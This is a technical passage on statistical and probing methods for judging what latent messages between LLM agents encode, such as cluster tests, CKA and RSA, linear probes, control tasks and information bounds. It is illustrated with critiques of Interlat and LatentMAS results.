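A message's silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1, and the average over all messages measures how compact and separate the groups are. The score suits round clusters and can be low for groups that are distinct but long and thin.

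*Nearest-neighbour agreement* is the share of a message's closest neighbours that share its label. It works for groups of any shape, but the agreement expected by chance depends on the groups' sizes. For the six ALFWorld templates, random labels would give an average agreement of 19%, ranging from 6% for the smallest group (looking at an object) to 27% for the largest (plain pick-and-place).

The third statistic comes from permutational multivariate analysis of variance, or PERMANOVA. With $N$ messages in $K$ groups of sizes $n_k$, and $d_{ij}$ as the distance between messages $i$ and $j$, it uses the total and within-group sums of squares:

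$$SS_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2, \qquad SS_W = \sum_{k}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j \in k}} d_{ij}^2$$

$$F = \frac{(SS_T - SS_W)/(K-1)}{SS_W/(N-K)}$$

A large $F$ means that the groups' centres are far apart relative to the spread within groups. To get a $p$-value, the investigator shuffles the labels $B$ times, recomputes $F$ each time, and counts the shuffles that equal or exceed the real value:

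$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{F_{\text{shuffled}} \ge F\}}{1 + B}$$

The same shuffles give a null distribution for the silhouette and for nearest-neighbour agreement. The six messages above can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so one can list every split instead of shuffling at random.

| Six messages, two types | Raw | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour has the same type | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
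| Average silhouette | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Share of variance between types | 0.03% | 50% |
| $F$ | 0.001 | 4 |
| $p$ over all ten splits | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Six messages can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, and the true split is one of them, so the $p$-value cannot fall below 0.1. With thousands of messages, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The share of variance between groups, $(SS_T - SS_W)/SS_T$, should therefore accompany the $p$-value.

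If several agents answer the same question, their messages resemble each other for that reason alone, so the investigator should shuffle the labels in whole blocks, one per question. To check whether message length explains the groups, the investigator can shuffle labels only among messages of similar length. If $F$ is no longer unusually large compared with its values under these shuffles, length alone may explain the result.

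### Location and spread

PERMANOVA is meant to detect differences in location, but differences in spread can trigger it too. Suppose two groups have the same centre, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be their variances summed over all dimensions. The numerator of $F$ then has the expected value

$$v_1\frac{n_2}{N} + v_2\frac{n_1}{N},$$

which gives more weight to the variance of the smaller group. The denominator gives more weight to the larger group. If 10 messages have variance 10 and 90 have variance 1, the numerator averages 9.1 and the denominator 1.83, a ratio of about 5. Shuffled labels give a ratio of about 1. PERMANOVA would then tend to report a difference between centres that coincide. If the larger group is the more variable one, the ratio is about 0.2, and the test can miss a real difference.

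The two expected values are the same when the groups are of equal size, so one remedy is to draw the same number of messages from each type. Another is to test spread separately, by comparing how far messages lie from the centre of their own group. A difference in spread is a form of organisation, but it would not be evidence that messages about heating and cooling occupy different regions.

### Comparing the geometry of two spaces

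Labels may capture only part of the structure in messages. A message about heating an egg might be closer to one about heating a potato than to one about heating a mug, though all three share a label. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares the pattern of similarities in two spaces. The investigator computes the similarity of every pair of messages before the adapter and again after it, and takes the rank correlation between the two lists. The spaces can have different numbers of dimensions because the method compares only the lists of similarities.

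*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) has a similar purpose. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the same $n$ messages in the two spaces, one per row, with the mean subtracted from each column. With $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, its linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)\operatorname{tr}(L^2)}}.$$

CKA is 1 if one space is a rotated or uniformly scaled copy of the other, but it can be close to 1 for unrelated spaces when there are few messages. In a space with far more dimensions than messages, random vectors are nearly equidistant, so any two random sets have almost the same geometry. For $n$ messages represented by independent normal vectors in $d$ dimensions, CKA is about $d/(d+n)$. With $d = 3{,}584$, this is 0.97 for 100 messages and 0.5 for 3,584. Real hidden states vary in fewer effective dimensions, which makes the bias smaller but harder to predict.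 A debiased version removes the cause of the bias, each message's similarity to itself, and averages about zero for unrelated spaces.

*Topographic similarity* replaces one of the two spaces with a description of the task. It is the correlation between how much two tasks differ and how far apart their messages are. For example, the tasks might be heating an egg, heating a potato, cooling an egg and cooling a potato, so that any two differ in the action, the object or both. If the messages encode the action and the object as two separate coordinates, the correlation is 1. If they encode only the action or only the object, it is 0.5, so an intermediate score has to be broken down by attribute to show which one the messages encode.

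Each message appears in many of the pairs behind these correlations, so the pairs are not independent. Treating the nearly five million pairs from 3,119 messages as separate observations would make almost any correlation look significant. To test significance, the investigator should shuffle whole messages in one of the spaces and recompute the statistic. Even then, these measures describe geometry and don't show whether it affects behaviour. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) addresses this with a similarity method that uses causal interventions to isolate and compare the behaviourally relevant activity in different networks.

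### Agents that communicated about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, re-created an earlier image game and found that two agents can develop nearly identical internal geometries that have little to do with the concepts an investigator has in mind. In the game, a sender and a receiver see the same two photographs, which show different kinds of object. The sender knows which one is the target and transmits one of 100 discrete symbols, and the receiver has to pick the target. Although the messages are discrete, the vectors that Bouchacourt and Baroni compared are continuous. They are the agents' internal representations of the photographs and the input features from a pre-trained image classifier.

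Of 100 training runs from different random starting points, 96 succeeded. In the successful runs, the RSA score between sender and receiver averaged 0.98, but each agent's score with the input features was only 0.33. In the four failed runs, the score between the agents was lower (0.39) and their scores with the input were higher (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver). Successful agents also represented photographs of the same concept less similarly than the input features did. On a standardised scale, the average similarity fell from 1.94 in the input to 0.57 in the sender.

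Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. The agents still chose the right target 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents trained on a harder version, in which sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two concepts, scored 87% on noise and 83% on photographs. For more than 99% of noise pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the other image became the target. This suggests that the symbols reflect a comparison between the two inputs rather than a fixed property of one.

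The noise test shows that the agents can succeed without recognising any object. They could use different features for photographs, but the low RSA scores and the reduced similarity within concepts make it unlikely that they relied on object categories. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) adds that experiments with fixed, pre-trained image features show how a language relates to those features, not to the agents' visual perception.

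The RSA scores were already above zero before training because the two agents had similar architectures and the same kind of random initial weights. A permutation null would not have revealed this, since shuffling also removes the shared input. An untrained network is needed to measure how much of a similarity comes from architecture and input alone, and an adapter needs the same untrained baseline.

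### Interlat's centroid shifts

Du and colleagues compared the mean-pooled messages before and after Interlat's adapter. For each ALFWorld template, they report $L$, how far the centre of its messages moved, and $R$, the median spread of those messages.

| Template | Ratio $L/R$ | Shift $L$ | Spread $R$ | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 0.209 | 1.742 | 8.347 | 848 |
| Heat, then place | 0.209 | 2.403 | 11.506 | 578 |
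| Cool, then place | 0.101 | 1.329 | 13.111 | 429 |
| Look at an object | 0.093 | 0.794 | 8.498 | 187 |
| Clean, then place | 0.055 | 0.989 | 17.839 | 632 |
| Look in a receptacle | 0.011 | 0.250 | 23.393 | 431 |

They describe the shifts as moderate in size but highly structured in direction. They write that execution-heavy templates undergo larger relative shifts, while observation-oriented ones remain more stable. From this they infer that the adapter keeps the overall geometry and adds a "task-aware semantic alignment".

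The relative shifts do not separate execution-heavy templates from observation templates. Cleaning and placing an object is as execution-heavy as heating and placing it, but its ratio of 0.055 is below the 0.093 for looking at an object. By the absolute shift $L$, all four execution templates move further than both observation templates. The ratio reverses the order of cleaning and looking because the cleaning messages are twice as spread out. Even the absolute ranking is weak evidence, since two templates picked at random from six would be the two lowest one time in fifteen.

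The ratios are also hard to interpret because Du and colleagues do not state whether they measured $L$ and $R$ in the full space or on the accompanying PCA plot, which shows the same shifts as arrows. Suppose messages vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1,000 dimensions, and the adapter moves a group's centre by 1 along one of them. In the full space, the spread is about 32 and the ratio is 0.03. On a two-dimensional plot, the spread is about 1.4, so the ratio is 0.7 if the plot includes that direction and 0 if it omits it.

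In either space, $L/R$ measures how far a group moved from its own starting point, not whether the groups became easier to tell apart. If every group moved the same large distance in the same direction, all the ratios would be high but the separation between groups would be unchanged. To support a claim that the adapter improves alignment with the task, Du and colleagues would need to compare silhouettes, neighbour agreement or the share of variance between templates before and after the adapter.

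### Why the shifts differ for almost any adapter

Different shifts for different templates are what one should expect from nearly any map, trained or random. Consider an affine adapter, which turns each state $x$ into $Wx + b$. Mean pooling commutes with such a map, so a group with mean $\mu_k$ before the adapter has mean $W\mu_k + b$ after it. Its centre therefore moves by

$$\Delta_k = (W - I)\mu_k + b,$$

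and the difference between the shifts of two groups is

$$\Delta_j - \Delta_k = (W - I)(\mu_j - \mu_k).$$

This is zero only if $W$ leaves the difference between the two original means unchanged, which a matrix with random entries almost never does. So groups with different means before the adapter will nearly always move by different amounts or in different directions.

Global rescaling can also produce the structured directions that Du and colleagues treat as a sign of selective reorganisation. If the adapter multiplies every vector by 1.2, groups centred at (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) move by (0.4, 0), (0, 0.2) and (−0.2, −0.2). Each group moves in a different direction and by a different distance, but the silhouettes are unchanged. A pure rotation would also move every centre that is not at the origin, without changing the distance between any two messages.

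Interlat's adapter contains self-attention, so it is not affine. For a general adapter, the shift $\Delta_k$ is the average displacement of the pooled messages in group $k$. There is no reason to expect an untrained attention layer to give every group the same shift.

Two controls would show what training contributed: an adapter with the same architecture but untrained weights, and a random map with a matched spectrum. For a linear adapter $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, the investigator builds the random map by replacing $U$ and $V$ with random orthogonal matrices. The new map stretches by the same factors as the old one, but in random directions. If the trained $W$ is close to the identity, it is fairer to randomise $W - I$ in this way and add the identity back, because a fully random $W$ would scatter the centres much further. Repeating this a thousand times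 gives a null distribution for the change in any cluster statistic. Du and colleagues report neither control for their shifts.

### Easier to read without being more informative

Even if the groups were more distinct after the adapter, the adapted message could not contain more information about the sender's input. Let $T$ be the type of chore, $M$ the message and $f(M)$ the adapter's output. As long as the adapter sees only the message, the data-processing inequality guarantees that

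$$I(T; f(M)) \le I(T; M),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about $T$ from knowing the other variable. The adapter's weights may contain general knowledge about chores from training, but they are the same for every message and cannot reveal which chore this sender was given.

An adapter can still make information much easier to use. In the earlier example of 100-dimensional messages, the type of chore affected only one coordinate, and the difference between types made up 9 of 307 units of variance, or 3%. An adapter that multiplies this coordinate by 10 raises the share to 900 of 1,297, or 69%. A plot that showed one blob would now show two clusters. But because this adapter is reversible, the best rule for identifying the type makes exactly as many mistakes as before.

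The matrix $W_a$ in LatentMAS shows that a map can also make information harder to read. Yang and colleagues trained probes to identify whether a question was about physics, chemistry or biology from the planner's twenty latent states in Qwen3-8B. The average score over the three subjects, out of 100, fell from 61.76 before $W_a$ to 51.73 after it. Such a matrix is generally invertible, and the rescaling that follows discards only each vector's length, so most of the information should have survived in a form that was harder for the probes to use. With only the first latent state, the score rose slightly, from 88.95 to 90.71. The probes were trained on 191 questions, so small differences may be due to chance.

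### Replacing LatentMAS's alignment matrix with the identity

Investigators can test whether a map between spaces improves the receiver's performance by swapping the map for a simpler one. Researchers have done this for $W_a$, the matrix LatentMAS applies to every latent step before feeding it back into the sender. Zou and colleagues present a projection in which unaligned hidden states drift away from ordinary input embeddings and $W_a$ brings them back. They also report that $W_a$ raises accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three benchmarks.

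*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, replaced $W_a$ with the identity matrix and found no significant drop in accuracy on any of three reasoning benchmarks. On code generation, a random matrix with a matched spectrum did better than $W_a$. The paper concludes that $W_a$ "may be functionally trivial". It describes $W_a$ as trained, but LatentMAS computes it from the model's existing weights with a formula.

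The formula explains part of this result. Some language models are *tied*, which means that they use the same matrix $W$ for input embeddings and output scores. The ridge solution is then

$$W_a = (W^\top W + \lambda I)^{-1} W^\top W.$$

In a tied model, $W_a$ multiplies a vector by $s^2/(s^2 + \lambda)$ along a direction in which $W$ has singular value $s$. Yang and colleagues used $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, which makes this factor almost exactly 1. $W_a$ is therefore nearly the identity, so replacing it with the identity tests very little.

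Yang and colleagues compared a tied and an untied model on seven benchmarks. Their version without $W_a$ still rescales each vector to the average length of an input embedding. They also ran the same chain of agents with no latent steps.

| Average accuracy (%) | With $W_a$ | Identity | No latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (tied) | 72.92 | 73.69 | 79.16 |
| Qwen3-8B (untied) | 64.20 | 81.47 | 81.64 |

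In the untied model, the matrix mapped output vectors onto input embeddings poorly, with an error of 0.919 on a scale where a matrix of zeros would score 1. It also harmed performance considerably, mostly in code generation. On the MBPP+ programming benchmark, Qwen3-8B solved 75.13% of problems with the identity matrix and 26.46% with $W_a$, largely because its answers no longer contained valid code.

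These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Zou and colleagues, who report 74.6% for LatentMAS on the same benchmark with the same model. Zou and colleagues tuned their settings and averaged three runs, while Yang and colleagues used twenty latent steps and one random seed. It is unclear which difference matters, so the harm from $W_a$ may depend on implementation details.

The last column of the table also limits what we can conclude from the identity result. With the identity matrix, Qwen3-8B scored about the same as the agents without latent steps. If the latent steps contribute nothing, changing the matrix cannot remove any benefit, so the absence of a drop does not show that alignment is unnecessary in a system whose messages help. The workshop study has the same problem on mathematical and scientific reasoning, where removing the transfer between agents entirely did not hurt performance.

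*StateBridge* (2026), another system that needs no training, uses an orthogonal map, which can rotate or reflect the sender's states but keeps all distances between them. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 82.4% with this map and 74.9% with one fitted by ridge regression, and the gap was widest on code generation. The paper attributes the loss to distorted distances between states. An orthogonal map leaves the silhouette, nearest-neighbour agreement and $F$ unchanged if they are computed from raw Euclidean distances. Unchanged cluster statistics therefore don't show that an adapter is useless, because it may be turning the message into coordinates that the receiver can use.

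## Training probes to find what a message encodes

Distances between messages combine all their dimensions, so cluster statistics can miss a fact encoded in only a few of them. A probe instead learns how much weight to give each dimension. The investigator trains it to predict a chosen variable, such as the type of chore, from some of the messages and scores its predictions on the rest. A good score is evidence that the messages are organised by that variable, but not that the receiver uses the variable or lacked it before the message arrived.

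### Fitting a probe

A probe should be trained to predict a variable whose value the investigator can establish for every message without looking at the message. For Interlat, the variable could be the chore's template or the object to fetch. Zhang and Emu chose whether the sender's own answer is correct, which has the advantage of not being stated in the receiver's prompt, but they report no results for it.

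As with clustering, the investigator can pool a message's positions or join them end to end. Joining them multiplies the number of dimensions, which can make the probe fail. The investigator can also train a separate probe for each position, which can show where in the message a fact is encoded.

Most investigators start with a linear probe. For a message vector $m$ and a variable $T$ with $K$ possible values, it computes

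$$p(T=k \mid m) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top m + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(w_j^\top m + b_j)}.$$

Training chooses the weights $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$ that make the correct values as probable as possible, with a penalty $\lambda \sum_k \|w_k\|^2$ to discourage large weights. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of whether models internally register errors in their reasoning, explains that linear probes are preferred because a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy through complicated boundaries that correspond to no direction in the model's hidden states.

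Even a linear probe is very flexible when the vectors are long. Interlat's 3,119 pooled messages have 3,584 dimensions each, so a linear probe can fit any set of labels on them perfectly, even random ones, unless some messages are exact linear combinations of others. Only the probe's score on new messages is therefore evidence of what the messages encode. Yang and colleagues used nested cross-validation for their probes of LatentMAS. They divided the questions into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They also split each training set three ways to choose the penalty.

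The penalty affects which direction the probe settles on as well as how well it predicts. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed this for probes that predict a number by least squares. Along a principal component $v$ of the hidden states, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the sample covariance between that component and the target, $\sigma_v^2$ is the component's variance and $n$ is the number of examples. A component unrelated to the target still has a chance covariance of about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. Take 8,000 examples and a target with standard deviation 1. Without a penalty, an irrelevant component with standard deviation 10 gets a weight of about 0.001, and one with standard deviation 0.01 gets a weight of about 1.1. The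 probe therefore leans most heavily on the components that vary least. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the weight on the quiet component falls to about 0.0001, and the weight on the loud one hardly changes.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by training probes to predict the birth years of 8,000 people from its hidden states. The probe without a penalty had a mean squared error of 0.067, against 0.251 for the best penalised probe. But altering the hidden states along the penalised probe's direction moved the model's output towards the intended decade, while altering them along the unpenalised probe's direction did not. They scored the probes on the same people they had trained them on, so part of the unpenalised probe's advantage is overfitting. With 4,096 dimensions, least squares would explain about half the variance of even 8,000 random numbers. They also tested a small transformer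 for which they could list every possible input, which eliminated sampling noise. The unpenalised probe again predicted best, but the direction it picked had almost no effect.

### Keeping near-duplicates on one side

ALFWorld builds its chores by combining a template with an object, a destination and a room, so the same chore can occur in several rooms. A random split would put some copies in the training set and others in the test set, so the probe could recognise individual chores without learning anything about chore types. If half the test messages had a near-copy in the training set, a probe that got all of those right and guessed the most common template for the rest would score about 64%. Even the sender that transmits random numbers seeded by its prompt would pass such a test if prompts repeated exactly.

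The remedy is to split the data so that the training and test sets share no chores or, better still, no objects. A probe trained on messages about eggs and mugs is then tested on whether it can identify heating in messages about a potato. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* applies this idea to planted errors. Because correct and corrupted texts also differ in digits, units and length, the study tests its probes on types of error absent from their training.

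Changing the setting between training and testing gives a probe an even harder test. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained probes on a vision model's features to locate figures in drawings. The correlation between predicted and true positions averaged 0.91 on new drawings in the same style and 0.65 on drawings of similar scenes in another style. To test probes on latent messages in a similar way, the investigator could reword the sender's instructions between training and testing, or ask for plans in a different format.

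### What the score has to beat

Du and colleagues examined Interlat's messages with PCA and did not use probes, but their label counts set the simplest baseline for one. Of the 3,119 messages, 848 concern plain pick-and-place chores, one of six task templates. A classifier that ignores the message and always guesses this template is right 27.2% of the time, well above the 16.7% it would score if the six were equally common.

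A probe can also score well overall while missing every example of a rare class, so Yang and colleagues report macro-F1. The F1 for a class combines the share of the probe's guesses of that class that are right with the share of the class's examples that it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the classes. Their baseline probe, which receives vectors of zeros, scores 21.67 out of 100 at telling physics, chemistry and biology questions apart. Always guessing a subject that makes up about 48% of the questions would give that score, with an F1 of 65 for that subject and 0 for the other two.

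A permutation null accounts for luck and overfitting. The investigator shuffles the labels, repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of penalty, and scores the result. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, did this ten times and subtracted the average accuracy on shuffled labels from the real one. For numerical targets, it reports the proportional reduction in error:

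$$1 - \frac{\text{error on real targets}}{\text{error on shuffled targets}}.$$

Ten shuffles are enough to estimate an average, but the smallest $p$-value they can give is 1/11, or 0.09.

A classifier trained on the sender's prompt is a much tougher baseline. An instruction to heat an egg before putting it away practically states the type of chore, so a classifier that counts the words in the instruction should identify the type nearly every time. A probe that reaches 99% on the messages would then show that they preserve the topic of the prompt, which is unsurprising. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, requires both a test with random labels and a comparison with the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between the groups. For Interlat, the investigator would need one such classifier for the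 chore's description and another for the text of the sender's plan.

Probing an untrained model with the same architecture shows how much of the score comes from passing the input through any large network. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that, with enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input. In their simulation, a probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from a random network with about 100 units. In the vision model, probes explained 88% of the variance in the figures' positions with trained weights and 33% with random weights. The random-weight result rose to 66% when they chose the probe's penalty by cross-validation instead of fixing it in advance. A baseline probe therefore needs as much tuning as the real one, or the comparison will overstate the effect of training. With Interlat, the investigator would have to run the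 untrained network on plans written by the trained sender, since an untrained model cannot write a plan.

### A single agent as the baseline

Even if a probe beats all of these, the information it finds may come from one model reading one question rather than from the exchange between agents. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, checked for this by also probing agents that work alone. It studied a four-agent system on mathematical reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and code generation. Linear probes on the hidden states identified the task almost perfectly, and the role of the agent that produced each state nearly as well. Probes could also predict whether the answer was correct, best from the middle layers, but they could do this equally well from the hidden states of a single agent working alone.

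The paper concludes that the apparent richness of latent communication reflects the geometry of the base model, not coordination between agents. The near-perfect scores for task and role fit this view, because mathematics, multiple-choice science and programming questions differ in vocabulary and answer format, and an agent's role is normally written in its prompt. The study also found that the agents' hidden states were highly redundant and that most of the representation space was effectively unused.

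The result for correctness is more interesting, because correctness is not written in any prompt. A probe may still be picking up the difficulty of the question, which a single agent can detect as well as a team can. The comparison shows that collaboration does not create the signal, but it does not show whether transmitting the signal would help. If one agent can detect that its own answer is probably wrong, that is still useful to a receiver that could not have worked it out. The signal is more likely to be redundant for a receiver that runs the same model on the same question, as in LatentMAS.

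### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can learn a task by memorising examples, even when the vectors contain no useful pattern. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an earlier language model, for the part of speech of each word. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. No rule of grammar can predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Their measure, *selectivity*, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

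A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second did nearly as well on the control task, whose labels have no linguistic meaning. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual method of regularizing such probes, did not reliably help.

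In a control task for latent messages, each distinct chore can take the place of a word. The investigator assigns "heat an egg" one random label and "cool a potato" another, and keeps those labels the same in every room. This control task conflicts with the advice to keep all copies of a chore on one side of the train-test split. If every chore in the test set is new, no probe can do better than chance on the control task, so selectivity will look high however flexible the probe is. The investigator therefore needs a second split, by room, to measure selectivity.

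Probing experiments need a separate control for position in the message. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run would recover the correct answer. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. As a control, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. It scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random successful state above a random failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes beat these controls by 0.28 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone did not explain their performance.

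*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks, arguing that a representation can encode what they require even though their labels are random. If the vectors make it easy to tell which word is which, a probe can look up the random labels with little capacity of its own. The paper uses this to explain why its own probe scored 74.48% on the control version of part-of-speech tagging, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. Latent messages usually contain plenty of detail about the agents' specific task, so low selectivity might reflect the richness of the messages as much as the flexibility of the probe.

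### How much effort the probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits that it takes to communicate the labels. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the messages but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first few labels without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next batch, spending $-\log_2 p$ bits on a label to which the probe gave probability $p$. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is the *online codelength*:

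$$L = |D_1|\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S}\,\sum_{j \in D_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid m_j)}$$

Here $D_1, \dots, D_S$ are the batches, $|D_1|$ is the number of labels in the first batch, $y_j$ is the label of message $m_j$, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probe after training on the first $b-1$ batches. A probe that learns a simple pattern early gives a shorter code than one that needs most of the data to predict well, even if their final accuracy is the same.

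Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with this measure and a probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Online codelength, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, so selectivity was negative. The codelength was still shorter for the real task, because the random labels took more data to learn. Voita and Titov also found that codelength changed little across ten probe settings, so researchers have less to gain from picking the setting that gives the best result.

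For Interlat's six templates, excluding the 14 messages labelled "other", the uncompressed code would take $3{,}105 \times \log_2 6$, or about 8,030 bits. A code based only on how common each template is would take about 7,650 bits, or 2.46 per message. A probe must need fewer bits than this frequency-based code to provide evidence that the messages encode the template.

### From accuracy to bits

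Probe accuracy also sets a lower limit on how much information a message carries about the variable. The probe's guess $\hat T$ depends only on the message, so the data-processing inequality gives $I(T;M) \ge I(T;\hat T)$. Fano's inequality then limits how uncertain $T$ can remain once the guess is known. If the probe errs with probability $e$,

$$I(T;M) \ge H(T) - h(e) - e\log_2(K-1),$$

where $H(T)$ is the entropy of the variable and $h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. For a variable with two equally common values, $H(T) = 1$ and the last term vanishes. An accuracy of 80% therefore implies at least $1 - h(0.2) = 0.28$ bits. For the six ALFWorld templates, 90% accuracy would imply at least 1.76 of the 2.46 bits, and the 27% that comes from always guessing pick-and-place implies nothing.

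These figures assume the investigator knows the probe's true accuracy. If a probe gets 80 of 100 test messages right, the data are consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 72% (at 95% confidence), which guarantees only 0.14 bits. The bound is also only a lower limit, because a message may contain the full bit in a form the probe decodes poorly.

A stricter limit applies to claims about the total information in a message. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can use $N$ samples to certify a lower bound much larger than $\ln N$ if the bound must hold with high confidence for every possible distribution. Suppose an investigator has $N$ pairs, each consisting of a sender's input and its message. The pairs could come from an endless supply, or from a fixed list of $10N^2$ pairs drawn from that supply beforehand.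 With the list, there is a 95% chance that no pair appears twice, and the sample then looks just as it would if the supply were endless. But the mutual information with the list cannot exceed $\log_2(10N^2)$ bits, because that many bits are enough to identify any entry. A lower bound that is valid in both cases can therefore rarely exceed this figure, which is 26.5 bits for 3,119 messages.

This limit does not affect a probe for six templates, since their entropy is only 2.46 bits. But a few thousand messages could never be enough to show that a channel uses more than a small fraction of the 40,000 bits that Liu gives as the raw capacity of one hidden state. Zhang and Emu cite the limit and treat their own measure as a lower bound from a finite sample.

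### What the message adds to the prompt

A message can carry many bits that the receiver already has. Interlat's receiver reads the chore in its prompt, so even a perfect probe for the type of chore would not show that the message tells it anything new. The relevant quantity is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(T;M \mid B) = H(T \mid B) - H(T \mid B, M),$$

where $B$ is everything the receiver has without the message.

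Suppose a receiver is prompted to either heat or cool an egg. The egg is equally likely to be in the fridge or the cabinet, and only the sender has seen where it is. In one version of the system, the message encodes the container directly but unreliably. In another, the prompt lists the two containers in random order, and the message encodes whether the egg is in the first or the second.

| Variable (invented figures) | Best accuracy from prompt alone | From message alone | From both | Bits the message adds |
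|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating or cooling | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0 |
| Container, encoded directly | 50% | 70% | 70% | At least 0.12 |
| Container, encoded as first or second | 50% | 50% | 100% | 1 |

The ordinary probe, which sees only the message, ranks these cases in exactly the wrong order. It scores highest on a fact that the receiver could read for itself, and no better than chance on the message that establishes where the egg is.

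In systems such as LatentMAS, the planner sees fixed instructions and the question, and its latent steps involve no random sampling. Its message is a deterministic function of a question that the solver also sees. The conditional information $I(T;M \mid B)$ is therefore zero for any variable $T$, because an observer with unlimited computing power could reconstruct the message from the question. The message can still help a real solver, whose computing power is limited. If the question asks for the factors of 8,051, a message that encodes 83 and 97 adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it saves the solver the work of factoring.

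*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) provides a measure that accounts for this. It fixes a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all linear probes, and defines $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid M)$ as the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can achieve when predicting $T$ from $M$. Usable information is how much lower this loss is with the message than without it. Unlike mutual information, it can increase through computation, so an adapter can raise it.

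Hewitt and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Probing*, combine the two ideas:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(M \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B, M)$$

To estimate it, the investigator trains one probe on $B$ alone and another on $B$ and the message together, then subtracts the second probe's log loss on new examples from the first probe's. When Hewitt and colleagues used the identity of each word as $B$, they found that part of speech was accessible in deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested. For a latent message, a reasonable choice for $B$ is the receiver's own hidden state after it has read its prompt without any message, so that the message isn't credited with what the receiver can work out without it by that point.

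The choice of probe family strongly affects what can be decoded. In the last row of the invented example, no linear probe can find the container, even when given both the prompt and the message, because the answer depends on how the two combine. A probe with a small hidden layer finds it easily. No family of probes matches the receiver exactly, and Yang and colleagues warn that the receiver's existing computation may not be able to access information that a separately trained probe can decode.

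### When a probe fails

A probe that does no better than its baselines shows only that this kind of probe, trained on this many examples, could not predict the variable from these vectors. The message may encode the variable in a non-linear form, or mean pooling may have removed the information. *Excess Separability* calls a negative result weak evidence of absence for this reason. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that scores depend on the regularization penalty, the optimizer, the stopping point, the handling of class imbalance, and the data split.

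A probe's score can fall even when the information is still there. Yang and colleagues' probes identified a question's subject much more accurately from the planner's first hidden state than from its first twenty joined together, although the twenty include the first. They also probed for the question's narrower subfield and, for comparison, ran the same probes on a planner that writes text.

| Planner, Qwen3-8B (macro-F1) | Subject, first state | Subject, twenty states | Subfield, first state | Subfield, twenty states |
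|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.96 | 94.67 | 43.72 | 62.11 |
| Latent | 88.95 | 61.76 | 47.12 | 22.58 |
| All zeros | 21.67 | 21.67 | 6.08 | 6.08 |

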